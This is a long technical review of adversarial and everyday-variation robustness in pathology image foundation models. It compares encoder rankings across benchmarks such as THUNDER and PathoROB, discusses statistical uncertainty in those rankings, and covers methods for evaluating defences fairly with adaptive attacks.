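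| Encoder | Clean F1 | F1 drop | F1 left | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 82.7 | 33.6 | 49.1 | 40.6% |
| UNI2-h | 83.9 | 34.3 | 49.6 | 40.9% |
| Phikon | 78.4 | 34.4 | 44.0 | 43.9% |
| Midnight | 82.9 | 36.3 | 46.6 | 43.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.8 | 44.0 | 28.8 | 60.4% |
| H-optimus-0 | 81.4 | 44.2 | 37.2 | 54.3% |
| CONCH | 80.2 | 55.0 | 25.2 | 68.6% |
| H-optimus-1 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 25.3 | 69.6% |
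| MUSK | 79.0 | 69.3 | 9.7 | 87.7% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 5.5 | 93.2% |

Phikon loses fewer points than Midnight but starts 4.5 points lower, so Midnight is ahead after the attack. Their relative drops are almost identical, so the two models compare differently on each of the three scores. UNI2-h also passes Virchow2. The largest reversal is between ViT-L/16 and H-optimus-0, whose drops are nearly equal although H-optimus-0 keeps 8.4 more points.

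The subtraction is approximate, because the clean scores come from the full test sets and the drops from random samples. At the largest budget, it gives Hibou-B, another pathology encoder, an impossible F1 score of −0.2. An error of a few tenths of a point could account for much of UNI2-h's half-point lead over Virchow2, but it could hardly explain Midnight's 2.6-point lead over Phikon. THUNDER's developers could remove the doubt by publishing F1 scores on the attacked tiles.

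The six pathology encoders trained with text lost 59 points on average, against 42 for the 11 trained on images alone. Text may not be the cause of the larger drop, though. KEEP, which learned from image–caption pairs, lost 44.7 points, fewer than three of the image-only encoders. The two general-purpose DINOv2 encoders, which learned from images alone, lost about 65. MUSK probably also faced larger pixel changes than most of the others because of its normalisation constants.

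Marza and colleagues then add up each encoder's ranks across the benchmark's tasks to get an overall order. H-optimus-1 ties for fifth overall although it ranks 17th under attack. Ranks also discard the size of a gap, so the 0.1 points between UNI2-h and Phikon count as much as the six points between MUSK and CONCHv1.5. The attack results are therefore a better guide than the combined list for choosing a robust encoder.

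### Do the ranks hold across budgets and datasets?

The encoders' ranking is fairly stable between the two smaller budgets, with a rank correlation of 0.89, calculated from the averages in the paper's appendix. The correlation falls to 0.21 between the middle and largest budgets. The table shows each encoder's F1 drop at each budget, with its rank in brackets.

| Encoder | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.0015 | ε = 0.035 |
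|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 4.0 (1) | 33.6 (1) | 72.8 (8) |
| UNI2-h | 4.7 (2) | 34.3 (2) | 76.7 (15) |
| Midnight | 5.8 (joint 7) | 36.3 (4) | 67.7 (2) |
| H-optimus-1 | 10.3 (15) | 58.0 (17) | 81.1 (23) |
| CLIP-B/32 | 23.7 (22) | 60.4 (18) | 65.6 (1) |

CLIP-B/32, a general-purpose model, ranks first by accuracy drop at the largest budget because its clean balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) was the lowest of all, at 66.8%. The attack removed nearly all of it. Six of the seven smallest drops at this budget belong to the six encoders with the lowest clean scores. The seventh belongs to Midnight, which does withstand the attack better, keeping about 15 F1 points compared with 10 for Virchow2 and 7 for UNI2-h. Once an attack brings most models close to zero, the accuracy drop mainly measures clean accuracy, so models with higher clean scores tend to rank lower.

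The ranking also changes between datasets. At the middle budget, Virchow2 lost less than UNI2-h on eight of the 12 datasets. On MHIST, a set of colorectal polyps, its drop was 19.4 points smaller. But on Camelyon17-WILDS, which contains lymph node tiles from several hospitals, Virchow2 lost 51.6 points and UNI2-h only 24.1. On the five two-class datasets, Midnight had the smallest average drop, 37.4 points, compared with 45.0 for Virchow2. Virchow2 ranks first overall because its average drop on the datasets with more classes was only 25.6 points.

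We can also use these results to check whether pretraining on the test slides helps. Midnight, which was pretrained only on TCGA, had the smallest drop of all 23 encoders on each of the three TCGA datasets. It lost an average of 27.5 points on those datasets and 39.3 on the other nine, where it ranked between third and 14th. Virchow2 and UNI2-h, whose pretraining slides are private, lost more on the TCGA datasets than on the others. These differences are consistent with an advantage from familiar slides. But Phikon, which was also pretrained only on TCGA, lost more on the TCGA datasets (39.8 points) than on the others (32.6). Familiarity alone therefore can't explain Midnight's result, but organisers should still publish scores with and without the TCGA datasets.

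### Why the transfer results give the opposite order

Virchow2 ranks first in THUNDER but collapsed under the universal pattern that Wang and colleagues built on UNI2-h. Both studies used CRC-100K, so the results are easy to set side by side:

| Encoder | F1 points lost to THUNDER's attack, ε = 0.0015 | F1 points lost to THUNDER's attack, ε = 0.035 | Accuracy points lost to the UNI2-h pattern, 20 levels |
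|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 21.0 | 76.2 | 71.7 |
| UNI2-h | 31.6 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| CONCH | 62.3 | 92.4 | 16.7 |

CONCH is the weakest of the three models under a direct attack and the strongest under the transferred pattern. Only the direct attack result reflects its robustness. That attack lowered CONCH's F1 by 92.4 points with changes of about two levels, or nine on the most generous reading of the budget. An attacker allowed 20 levels could use the same changes, so CONCH's worst-case performance at 20 levels must be close to zero. CONCH did well against the transferred pattern only because noise built on UNI2-h transfers poorly to it.

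Virchow2 tolerates extremely small changes better than most encoders but fails, like the others, when the changes are larger, so its two results are consistent.

### Are larger models more fragile?

Liu and colleagues link larger model size to greater fragility, based on three models. Under the most damaging attack on each task, CHIEF, the smallest, lost 7 points on average, TITAN lost 22, and PRISM, the largest, lost 43. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the models also differ in ways other than size. The order also doesn't hold on every task, since TITAN lost more than PRISM on lymph nodes when one tile was altered.

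Yajnik and colleagues found a weak trend in the other direction, with larger models tending to be slightly more robust. They tested 12 pathology encoders and two convolutional networks under 11 kinds of image change, including blur, rotation, stain variation and gradient-optimised pixel noise. The correlation between size and robustness ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 depending on the dataset. The gains stopped at roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, and the billion-parameter encoders did no better and sometimes worse. The convolutional networks are both small and fragile, so they may account for part of the correlation. Most of the changes occur without an attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence about robustness to attacks.

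THUNDER is a more direct test because it attacks smaller and larger models from the same families. The table shows the drop in F1 at the middle budget.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibou | 52.8 (86 million parameters) | 40.0 (307 million) | Larger |
| UNI | 42.8 (307 million) | 34.3 (681 million) | Larger |
| Phikon | 34.4 (86 million) | 45.6 (307 million) | Smaller |
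| DINOv2 | 65.8 (86 million) | 64.5 (307 million) | Larger |
| ViT | 46.8 (86 million) | 44.0 (307 million) | Larger |
| CLIP | 60.4 (86 million) | 67.8 (307 million) | Smaller |

The larger model did better in four of the six families. These pairs don't isolate the effect of size, because UNI2-h and Phikon-v2 also had more training data than their predecessors. Models of equal size differ just as much. Virchow and Virchow2 both have 632 million parameters and lost 41.1 and 33.6 F1 points. H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and Midnight all have 1.1 billion and lost between 36.3 and 58.0. Across the 11 image-only pathology encoders, the rank correlation between size and F1 drop is almost exactly zero.

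The claim that larger pathology models are more fragile therefore has little support. Testing it properly would require training the same architecture at several sizes on the same slides.

The two benchmarks also rank the Phikon encoders differently. Yajnik and colleagues place Phikon-v2 among the most robust encoders and the original Phikon among the weaker ones, while THUNDER ranks the original third and Phikon-v2 11th. The studies used different perturbations, datasets and scores, so both results could be correct, but a hospital could choose a different version of Phikon depending on which paper it read.

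### Confidence intervals

A score from a sample of tiles has a margin of error. If the tiles are independent, the 95% margin for a robust accuracy *p* measured on *n* tiles is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±1 point for 10,000 tiles and ±14 points for 50. THUNDER's attack on PatchCamelyon seems to have used about 50 tiles, so each additional error changes balanced accuracy by about two points. The published interval for Virchow2's F1 drop runs from 43.0 to 73.6.

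That dataset alone is enough to make the order of the top models uncertain. If we combine the published intervals for all 12 datasets and treat their errors as independent, Virchow2's 0.7-point lead over UNI2-h has a margin of error of about ±2.3 points. Removing PatchCamelyon increases the lead to 2.2 points and moves Phikon ahead of UNI2-h into second place. The attack should be rerun on several thousand PatchCamelyon tiles before anyone relies much on the order of the top three.

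Tiles from one patient tend to succeed or fail together, so the simple formula usually gives margins that are too narrow. With *m* tiles per patient and a correlation *c* between tiles from the same patient, *n* tiles carry about as much information as

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. The 7,180 test tiles of CRC-100K come from 50 patients, or about 144 each. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 470 independent tiles, and the margin at 50% accuracy grows from ±1.2 to ±4.5 points. A bootstrap handles this without a formula. The software draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all the tiles of each patient it draws, recalculates the score and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Marza and colleagues used a bootstrap with 3,000 repeats but do not mention grouping tiles by patient.

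The order might not hold on new tasks, because the gap between Virchow2 and UNI2-h varies widely across the 12 datasets. If these datasets were a random sample of possible tasks, the average gap would be 0.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly ±8. Adding different datasets would reduce that uncertainty, but testing more tiles from the same ones would hardly help.

### Paired tests and ties

A benchmark should attack both encoders on the same tiles, because comparing them tile by tile is usually more precise than comparing their averages. Suppose encoder A gets 600 of 1,000 attacked tiles right and B gets 630. If we ignore the pairing, B leads by 3 points with a margin of ±4.3, so the lead could be chance. Now suppose the encoders differ on only 90 tiles, with B alone right on 60 and A alone right on 30. If they were equally robust, each would be right on about half of these tiles, and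 a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests. The paired margin is ±1.9 points, so B is ahead. If they instead differed on 530 tiles, split 280 to 250, chance could easily explain the same 3-point lead.

This calculation is a binomial test on the disagreements, and it also assumes that the tiles are independent. When each patient contributes many tiles, organisers should instead bootstrap the difference between the two encoders by resampling patients.

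Testing every pair of models produces false positives. Comparing 23 encoders means testing 253 pairs, or 3,036 tests across 12 datasets. If all the encoders were equally good, about 152 of these tests would still look significant at the usual 5% level. Marza and colleagues address this in their comparison of clean accuracy by using binomial tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. They did not apply these tests to the attack results, where the tests would be at least as useful.

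Organisers also need to decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter. With a threshold of two points, for example, the interval for the difference between two encoders leads to one of three verdicts:

| Interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Excludes zero and extends beyond two points | One encoder is ahead |
| Lies entirely between −2 and +2 points | Tie |
| Includes zero and extends beyond two points | Unresolved, so test more patients or datasets |

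Two encoders are tied only if there is evidence that their scores are close. If the test was too small to separate them, the result is unresolved. Virchow2's lead over UNI2-h in THUNDER is unresolved because its interval runs from about −1.6 to +3.0 points. The leaderboard should give both encoders the same range of possible ranks instead of ranking one above the other.

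## Everyday variation compared with deliberate attack

Unfamiliar stains and scanners almost certainly cause more errors in hospitals than attackers do. Published results give little reason to think that encoders that tolerate this everyday variation also resist attacks, which would let a benchmark run one test and skip the other. Phikon came third of 23 encoders in THUNDER's attack test, yet its embeddings of lymph node tiles group almost entirely by hospital. CONCHv1.5 copes well with hospital differences but loses nearly all its accuracy under attack.

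### PathoROB and the robustness index

Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, and an encoder's embeddings record those differences along with the biology. If most tumours in a training set come from one hospital, a head can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the PathoROB benchmark to measure this risk. Its four datasets cover 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centres.

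PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, comes from counting neighbours. For each tile *i*, software finds the *k* tiles with the most similar embeddings, ignoring tiles from the same slide. *SOᵢ* is the number of neighbours with the same class but from another hospital, and *OSᵢ* is the number with another class but from the same hospital. The index adds these counts over all tiles:

$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

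An index of 1 means that biology decides which tiles are neighbours, and 0 means that the hospital does. The formula leaves out neighbours that match on both class and hospital, or on neither, because they can't show which of the two matters more. Here is a made-up example with *k* = 11:

| Tile | Same class, same hospital | Same class, other hospital (*SO*) | Other class, same hospital (*OS*) | Other class, other hospital |
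|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal, hospital B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index is (3 + 1) / (5 + 5) = 0.4, so the hospital has slightly more influence than the biology. The third tile adds nothing to either sum, which is common in practice. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) found that only 10% to 46% of tiles counted towards the index on Camelyon, PathoROB's lymph node dataset, depending on the encoder. Two encoders' scores can therefore rest on largely different tiles. The paper's alternative gives every tile a score by comparing its average distance to its five nearest *SO* tiles with that to its five nearest *OS* tiles. It ranks encoders almost identically to the index (a rank correlation of 0.95), so the uncounted tiles probably have little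 effect on the ranking.

All 20 foundation models that Kömen and colleagues tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, reports that a tile's hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best, as did models trained with text.

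Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced an earlier form of the index and tested ten models. That version was a ratio with a break-even point of 1. Virchow2 scored 1.2, which would be impossible on PathoROB's scale.

The index seems to predict the errors it is meant to. Grisi and colleagues trained heads on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided, then tested them on data without that link. Encoders with a higher index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets.

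### From embeddings to diagnoses

Slides from a single hospital can also differ enough to cause errors in a head's predictions. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven encoders on nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient at one Dutch centre. The slide a tile came from could be identified from the tile's embedding 81–90% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

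Ebbert and Della Corte then used nearest-neighbour heads to label each tile as benign or as one of three Gleason patterns, the standard grades of prostate cancer. Accuracy was 72–80% when the training tiles came from the same slide, but only 47–60% when they came from the other eight slides. On a new patient, the weakest encoders were therefore barely more accurate than labelling every tile "pattern 4", which would average about 46% across the nine slides.

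However, recording a slide's identity isn't always harmful. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, revealed the slide most often (90%) and also had the highest accuracy on new slides (60%). With only one slide per patient, the test can't separate the look of the stain from the look of that patient's tissue. Nine slides are also too few for a reliable ranking. The paper gives Virchow2's gap between familiar and new slides as 20.2 percentage points, which appears to be wrong because the model's two reported accuracies differ by 24.6. The larger figure would move Virchow2 from the second-smallest gap to the fourth-smallest.

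Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, asked whether these effects persist once an aggregator has combined a slide's tiles. They used six encoders and four two-class tasks, with slides from two hospitals for each task. They kept the size of the training sets fixed and varied how closely hospital and diagnosis coincided, as measured by Cramér's V. This is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if, for example, every benign slide comes from one hospital and every malignant slide from the other. Hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test slides, so a tool that had learned only to recognise the hospital would score 50%.

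Accuracy fell as V rose, which shows that hospital bias reaches slide-level predictions. Some loss is unavoidable at V = 1, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the disease from the hospital. Carretero and colleagues therefore scored each encoder by the area under its curve of balanced accuracy against V. With an attention-based aggregator, CONCH averaged 85.0 and KEEP 76.5, ahead of Virchow2 (72.2), UNI2 (71.9) and H-optimus-1 (67.7). Five of the six encoders did worse with TransMIL, an aggregator that lets tiles influence one another.

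They also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical offset and spread from the embeddings, but it lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and task. Kömen and colleagues had more success with corrections applied after training, but theirs did not eliminate hospital-driven errors either.

### Searching for the worst realistic change

PathoROB uses variation that hospitals happened to produce, while a pixel attack looks for the most damaging small change of any kind. Yajnik and colleagues took a middle course and looked for the most damaging change of a realistic kind, using a toolbox called REET. Let *T*(*x*; φ) be a tile *x* after a change such as blur or restaining, with φ as its settings and φ₀ as the settings that leave the tile unchanged. For an encoder *f*, a head *h* and a correct label *y*, REET looks for

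$$\max_{\phi:\ d(\phi,\,\phi_0)\,\le\,\varepsilon} L\big(h(f(T(x;\phi))),\, y\big)$$

The distance *d* measures how far the settings are from φ₀, so ε here limits the strength of the blur or stain change rather than the change to each pixel. REET uses gradients where possible, as with stain and pixel noise, and tries random settings for changes such as rotation, cropping and compression.

Searching for errors can reveal many more of them than random testing. If a head misclassifies a tile at only one of 20 equally likely stain settings, a single random test has a 5% chance of finding the error, while testing all 20 settings always finds it.

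Yajnik and colleagues repeat the search at *L* evenly spaced strengths, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their Perturbation Performance Index is the average AUROC over those strengths:

$$PPI = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} AUC(\tau_l)$$

A model with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 at four strengths would score 0.69. Noise, brightness changes and compression reduced performance most, with indices of about 0.4 to 0.6. Stain and colour changes gave indices of about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zoom gave about 0.8 to 1.0.

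This order depends partly on the ranges Yajnik and colleagues chose. Allowing twice as much noise would lower the index for noise for the same models. The most damaging group also combines everyday compression with noise that REET optimises by gradient, which is effectively an attack. A benchmark should therefore report optimised noise separately from changes that a laboratory could cause by accident.

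### Comparing the rankings

Fourteen pathology encoders appear in both Grisi and colleagues' Camelyon results and THUNDER's attack test. The table shows seven of them, with their ranks among the 14 in brackets, alongside Yajnik and colleagues' findings.

| Encoder | Robustness index on Camelyon | F1 drop under THUNDER's attack | Realistic worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 (1) | 33.6 (1) | Among the best |
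| CONCHv1.5 | 0.774 (2) | 75.3 (14) | Not tested |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.664 (4) | 58.0 (12) | No better than mid-sized encoders |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 (7) | 34.3 (2) | Among the best |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 (12) | 45.6 (9) | Among the best |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 (13) | 40.0 (5) | Among the weakest |
| Phikon | 0.009 (14) | 34.4 (3) | Among the weakest |

Virchow2 does well on all three tests, but most encoders do not. Across the 14 encoders, the rank correlation between hospital robustness and attack resistance is −0.14, or essentially none. The three encoders trained with text lower the correlation because they tend to do well on hospital differences and badly under attack, but removing them raises it only to 0.08. Fourteen encoders are too few to rule out a moderate link, but one test could replace the other only if the link were much stronger than that. A stronger attack might improve the agreement,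 since THUNDER's takes only five steps with a tiny perturbation budget.

Slide-level models show a similar mismatch. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on prostate biopsies from two hospitals, again strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. On average, PRISM lost 7.8% of its above-chance accuracy and TITAN lost 18.9%. But under the one-tile attacks by Liu and colleagues, PRISM lost about twice as much accuracy as TITAN.

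*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that TITAN also held up well when researchers restained and rescanned sarcoma slides under controlled conditions, especially if the training set included a few slides with varied stains. But altering a single tile misled it on most lymph node slides.

### Steady embeddings and fragile predictions

THUNDER also directly tests how stable embeddings are when images change. Marza and colleagues applied 15 kinds of random change, including crops, blur, colour shifts and simulated stain variation, to 1,000 images from each dataset, then measured the cosine similarity between each image's embeddings before and after. A similarity of 1 means that the embedding kept its direction.

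| Group of encoders | Average similarity | Average F1 drop under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pathology encoders trained on images alone | 0.75 | 42 |
| 6 pathology encoders trained with text | 0.84 | 59 |
| 6 general-purpose encoders | 0.89 | 58 |

The groups with more stable embeddings lost more performance under attack. DINOv2-L, a general-purpose encoder, had an embedding similarity of 0.99 after a simulated stain change but lost 64.5 F1 points under attack.

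The linear classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose half its weights are +0.0001 and half are −0.0001. Brightening the whole tile by 20 levels leaves the score at +10 because the effects cancel, but an attack that changes each pixel by one level lowers it to about −5. Everyday changes usually alter many pixels together in a few typical ways, so an encoder can be insensitive to all of them and still be highly sensitive to some other pattern.

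A model can also withstand a small attack but fail under an everyday change in brightness. If every weight were +0.00005 and the clean score were still +10, a one-level attack would lower the score to +2.5, which would not change the prediction. Darkening the tile by 20 levels would lower the clean score by about 150 and change the prediction.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from the measure. An encoder that returned nearly the same embedding for every tile would look perfectly steady but be useless for diagnosis. Suppose a stain change leaves a similarity of 0.95 in encoder A and 0.85 in encoder B, but unrelated tiles average 0.90 in A and 0.20 in B. The change moves A's embedding half as far as switching to an unrelated tile would (0.05 out of 0.10), and B's less than a fifth as far (0.15 out of 0.80). B is therefore steadier relative to how far apart it places unrelated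 tiles. General-purpose encoders may resemble A, because all stained tissue looks alike compared with the everyday photographs they were trained on. Marza and colleagues could check this by reporting the average similarity between unrelated tiles for each encoder.

Among the 11 image-only pathology encoders, those that are steadier under everyday variation also tend to resist attacks somewhat better, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. With so few encoders this could be chance, but it is a reason not to rule out a link.

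Simulated stain changes are also a poor substitute for real differences between hospitals. Hibou-L had a similarity of 0.96 after the same stain change, among the highest of the pathology encoders, but its robustness index on Camelyon was close to zero.

### Fine-tuning for hospital robustness

A stronger test of the link is to improve an encoder's tolerance of hospital differences and see whether its resistance to attack improves too. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) provide this comparison for ten encoders, each retrained to make its embeddings less sensitive to scanners and stains. In the main text, they describe the method as lightweight and label-free but don't give its steps. They don't present it as adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images.

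The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten encoders improved. Phikon-v2 changed most visibly. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings of lymph node tiles clustered by hospital, regardless of whether a tile contained tumour. Afterwards they clustered by tumour label, although fine-tuning had used no slides from those hospitals. Average scores on slide-level tasks and on predicting gene activity also rose slightly.

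Filiot and colleagues tested attacks only with THUNDER's default settings. The drop in F1 shrank for all ten encoders, from an average of 35.3 points to 26.2. Clean scores with a linear head changed by at most 1.4 points, so the encoders kept more accuracy under this attack. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Robustness index, before → after | F1 drop under attack, before → after |
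|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 31.1 → 7.7 |
| Midnight | 0.759 → 0.924 | 35.7 → 23.2 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 40.6 → 28.6 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 41.9 → 38.8 |

This is the best evidence that the two kinds of robustness are connected, but the size of one gain poorly predicts the size of the other. Across the ten encoders, the two gains have a rank correlation of only 0.15. Phikon-v2 gained the most on the index and nearly the least under attack, while Virchow2 gained little on the index and by far the most under attack. The scores themselves correlate at 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.51 after, though with ten encoders either correlation could be due to chance.

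Virchow2's result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because THUNDER's short attack may search badly on the fine-tuned encoder. A stronger attack would show whether the gain is real. Filiot and colleagues also ran THUNDER in mixed precision, which stores some numbers in only 16 bits to save time and could have weakened the attack. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, about five times the attack's budget of 0.0015, so rounding would erase many of the attacker's changes to bright pixels. For the six original encoders in both studies, Filiot and colleagues found drops 0.6 to 3.7 points smaller than Marza and colleagues had reported, which is consistent with a slightly weakened attack but could have other causes. Benchmarks should run attacks this small in full precision.

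### Two scores, reported side by side

A benchmark should report both scores rather than their average. For example, encoder A, with a robustness index of 0.9 and 10% accuracy under attack, has the same average (0.5) as encoder B, with an index of 0.5 and 50% accuracy under attack. But a hospital that receives slides from many laboratories would probably want A, and one worried about tampering would want B.

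Clean accuracy can't replace the everyday score either. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested models that predict a genetic feature of colorectal cancer and found that their tolerance of staining variation was only partly related to their overall performance. Most models did slightly worse on weakly stained slides, but some did better.

Adding the hospital score takes little compute, because PathoROB contains about 100,000 tiles and each needs only one ordinary encoding. The robustness index is only a proxy for errors, so organisers should also publish accuracy on hospitals absent from the head's training data. The everyday score should include REET's realistic changes as its worst case.

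Organisers should also test whether hospital bias makes a model easier to attack. Filiot and colleagues show that changing the scanner shifts H-optimus-0's embeddings by a roughly constant amount. An attacker might be able to imitate that shift with small pixel changes, so that a tumour tile appears to come from a hospital the head associates with healthy tissue. Organisers could train one head on data in which hospital and diagnosis coincide and another on balanced data, then attack both using the same tiles. If the biased head fails under smaller pixel changes, reducing hospital bias would also make attacks harder.

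## Testing defences fairly

A fair test of a defence must use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Otherwise the test can show only that noise built for an unprotected model fails on a protected one, and an attacker may just need to search for new noise with the defence switched on.

Researchers learned this from many failed defences. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference only hid the gradients that attacks rely on. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can still bypass even state-of-the-art defences that adjust a model's output scores.

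### Masked gradients and random preprocessing

A defence can stop gradient attacks without removing any adversarial images. Suppose software rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of eight before encoding a tile. Raising a value from 121 to 122 has no effect, because both round to 120. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a value from 123 to 125 moves the rounded value from 120 to 128, so the defence enlarges a two-level change to eight levels.

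If a defence's rounding step blocks gradients, an evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA applies the rounding when computing the prediction, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the values unchanged. This approximation works because rounded values stay close to the originals.

Random preprocessing causes a different problem. If the software adds fresh noise or shifts the tile slightly each time, a gradient from one run may not suit the next. The attacker should instead look for a change that works on average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

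$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L\big(h(f(t_r(x+\delta))),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here *t_r* is the preprocessing with random draw *r*. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for *m* draws and uses the average. An attacker without access to the head can replace *L* with the distance the embedding moves.

Averaging more draws makes the estimated direction more reliable. Suppose that raising one colour value increases the loss by 1 unit on average, but the effect varies between draws, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right direction 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right direction 98% of the time. Evaluators should keep doubling the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

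*DRIFT* (2025), which tests a random defence for photographs, combines BPDA and EOT and then checks the gradients. It moves each image a tiny distance in ten random directions and compares the actual change in loss with the change the gradient predicts, using the same random draws for both. It also reports the size of the gradients. Both checks are necessary because the comparison alone would show perfect agreement for the rounding defence, where the gradient predicts no change and a tiny movement causes none.

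Averaging removes random variation but not a fixed bias. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point about its own defence, which systematically distorts the scores an attacker sees. The paper therefore adds a second adaptive attack, which reverses direction when progress stalls, and reports the result of whichever attack does more damage as its main result. An attacker with the weights could go further and compute gradients on the model without the distortion.

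If a defence is randomised, an attacker can submit the same file repeatedly until the defence fails. Organisers should therefore publish both the model's average accuracy over ten random draws and the share of tiles it gets right on all ten.

### Blur and random noise

Blurring is an obvious defence against a universal pattern made largely of fine detail. Wang and colleagues tested three strengths of blur, described by numerical aperture (a measure of how much detail a microscope can resolve) as about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. By the usual resolution formula, wavelength divided by twice the aperture, the finest detail left in green light is about 2, 6 and 11 micrometres across. A lymphocyte nucleus is roughly 7 micrometres wide, so the strongest blur merges neighbouring nuclei.

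Blur restores most of the lost accuracy, but only if the attacker hasn't planned for it. Wang and colleagues' adaptive search looked for a pattern that lowers the similarity between embeddings of blurred tiles, and that pattern harmed all seven encoders with the filter on. An encoder with a fixed filter in front of it still has gradients that an attacker can use. Smooth, broad noise can pass through the filter almost unchanged while staying within the same 20-level budget.

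The software could blur only the copy of a slide that it sends to the encoder and leave the original for pathologists to read. Wang and colleagues' objection that the loss of image quality is clinically unacceptable would then not apply, and any harm from blurring would appear as a drop in the encoder's clean accuracy. The nine-class tissue task may understate that drop, because colour alone separates most of its classes. Grading would be a better test, since it depends more on the shape of glands and nuclei.

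Liu and colleagues tried adding random noise of up to one level to every tile of an attacked slide. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Model and task | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, tumour in lymph nodes | 95.30 | 58.56 | 95.64 |
| CHIEF, tumour in lymph nodes | 84.31 | 56.21 | 86.58 |
| TITAN, tumour in lymph nodes | 98.32 | 42.79 | 98.49 |
| PRISM, kidney cancer subtype | 89.95 | 52.92 | 89.35 |
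| CHIEF, kidney cancer subtype | 96.39 | 90.21 | 95.45 |
| TITAN, kidney cancer subtype | 94.50 | 79.30 | 94.33 |

The recovery is almost complete, but Liu and colleagues report no attack designed to account for the noise. They also don't report accuracy on clean slides with added noise, which is the accuracy a hospital would get in routine use.

The size of the recovery is suspicious. In the made-up linear classifier from the first section, a four-level attack lowers the score by about 60, while random one-level noise typically moves it by about 0.02, far too little to undo the attack. A real encoder isn't linear, so the attack may rely on a weak spot so narrow that slight noise moves the tile out of it. Re-encoding every tile may also have removed the mismatch in tile preparation suspected earlier. CHIEF finished 2.3 points above its clean score on the lymph node task, which undoing the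 attack can't explain by itself. Repeating the defence with the noise set to zero would help separate these explanations, because any recovery that remained couldn't be due to the noise.

A noise-aware attack on one tile per slide is computationally feasible because the attacker can keep the clean embeddings of the other tiles fixed and average gradients over noise on the altered tile alone. With 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step, attacking 300 slides takes 600,000 gradient calculations. The final score should then come from slides with fresh noise on every tile.

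### Secret tokens

A vision transformer converts each small square of an image into a list of numbers called a token. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, add a few extra tokens, the same for every image, and leave the network's weights unchanged. If *r* stands for the extra tokens, *x* for a clean image and *x_adv* for an attacked one, training maximises

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x_{adv}]),\,f(x)\big)$$

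The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were. The second pulls the embeddings of attacked images back towards their clean positions.

On everyday photographs attacked with a budget of eight levels, ten such tokens raised the accuracy of the large version of DINOv2 from 0.3% to 62.9%. Clean accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 84.2%. Pulfer and colleagues computed the noise on the network without its tokens, which they assume stay secret. They call the attacks white-box, but in practice these are transfer attacks from the unprotected model to the protected one. They also ran AutoAttack, a stronger attack, which left 60.1% accuracy, but they again aimed it at the original network, so that test wasn't adaptive either.

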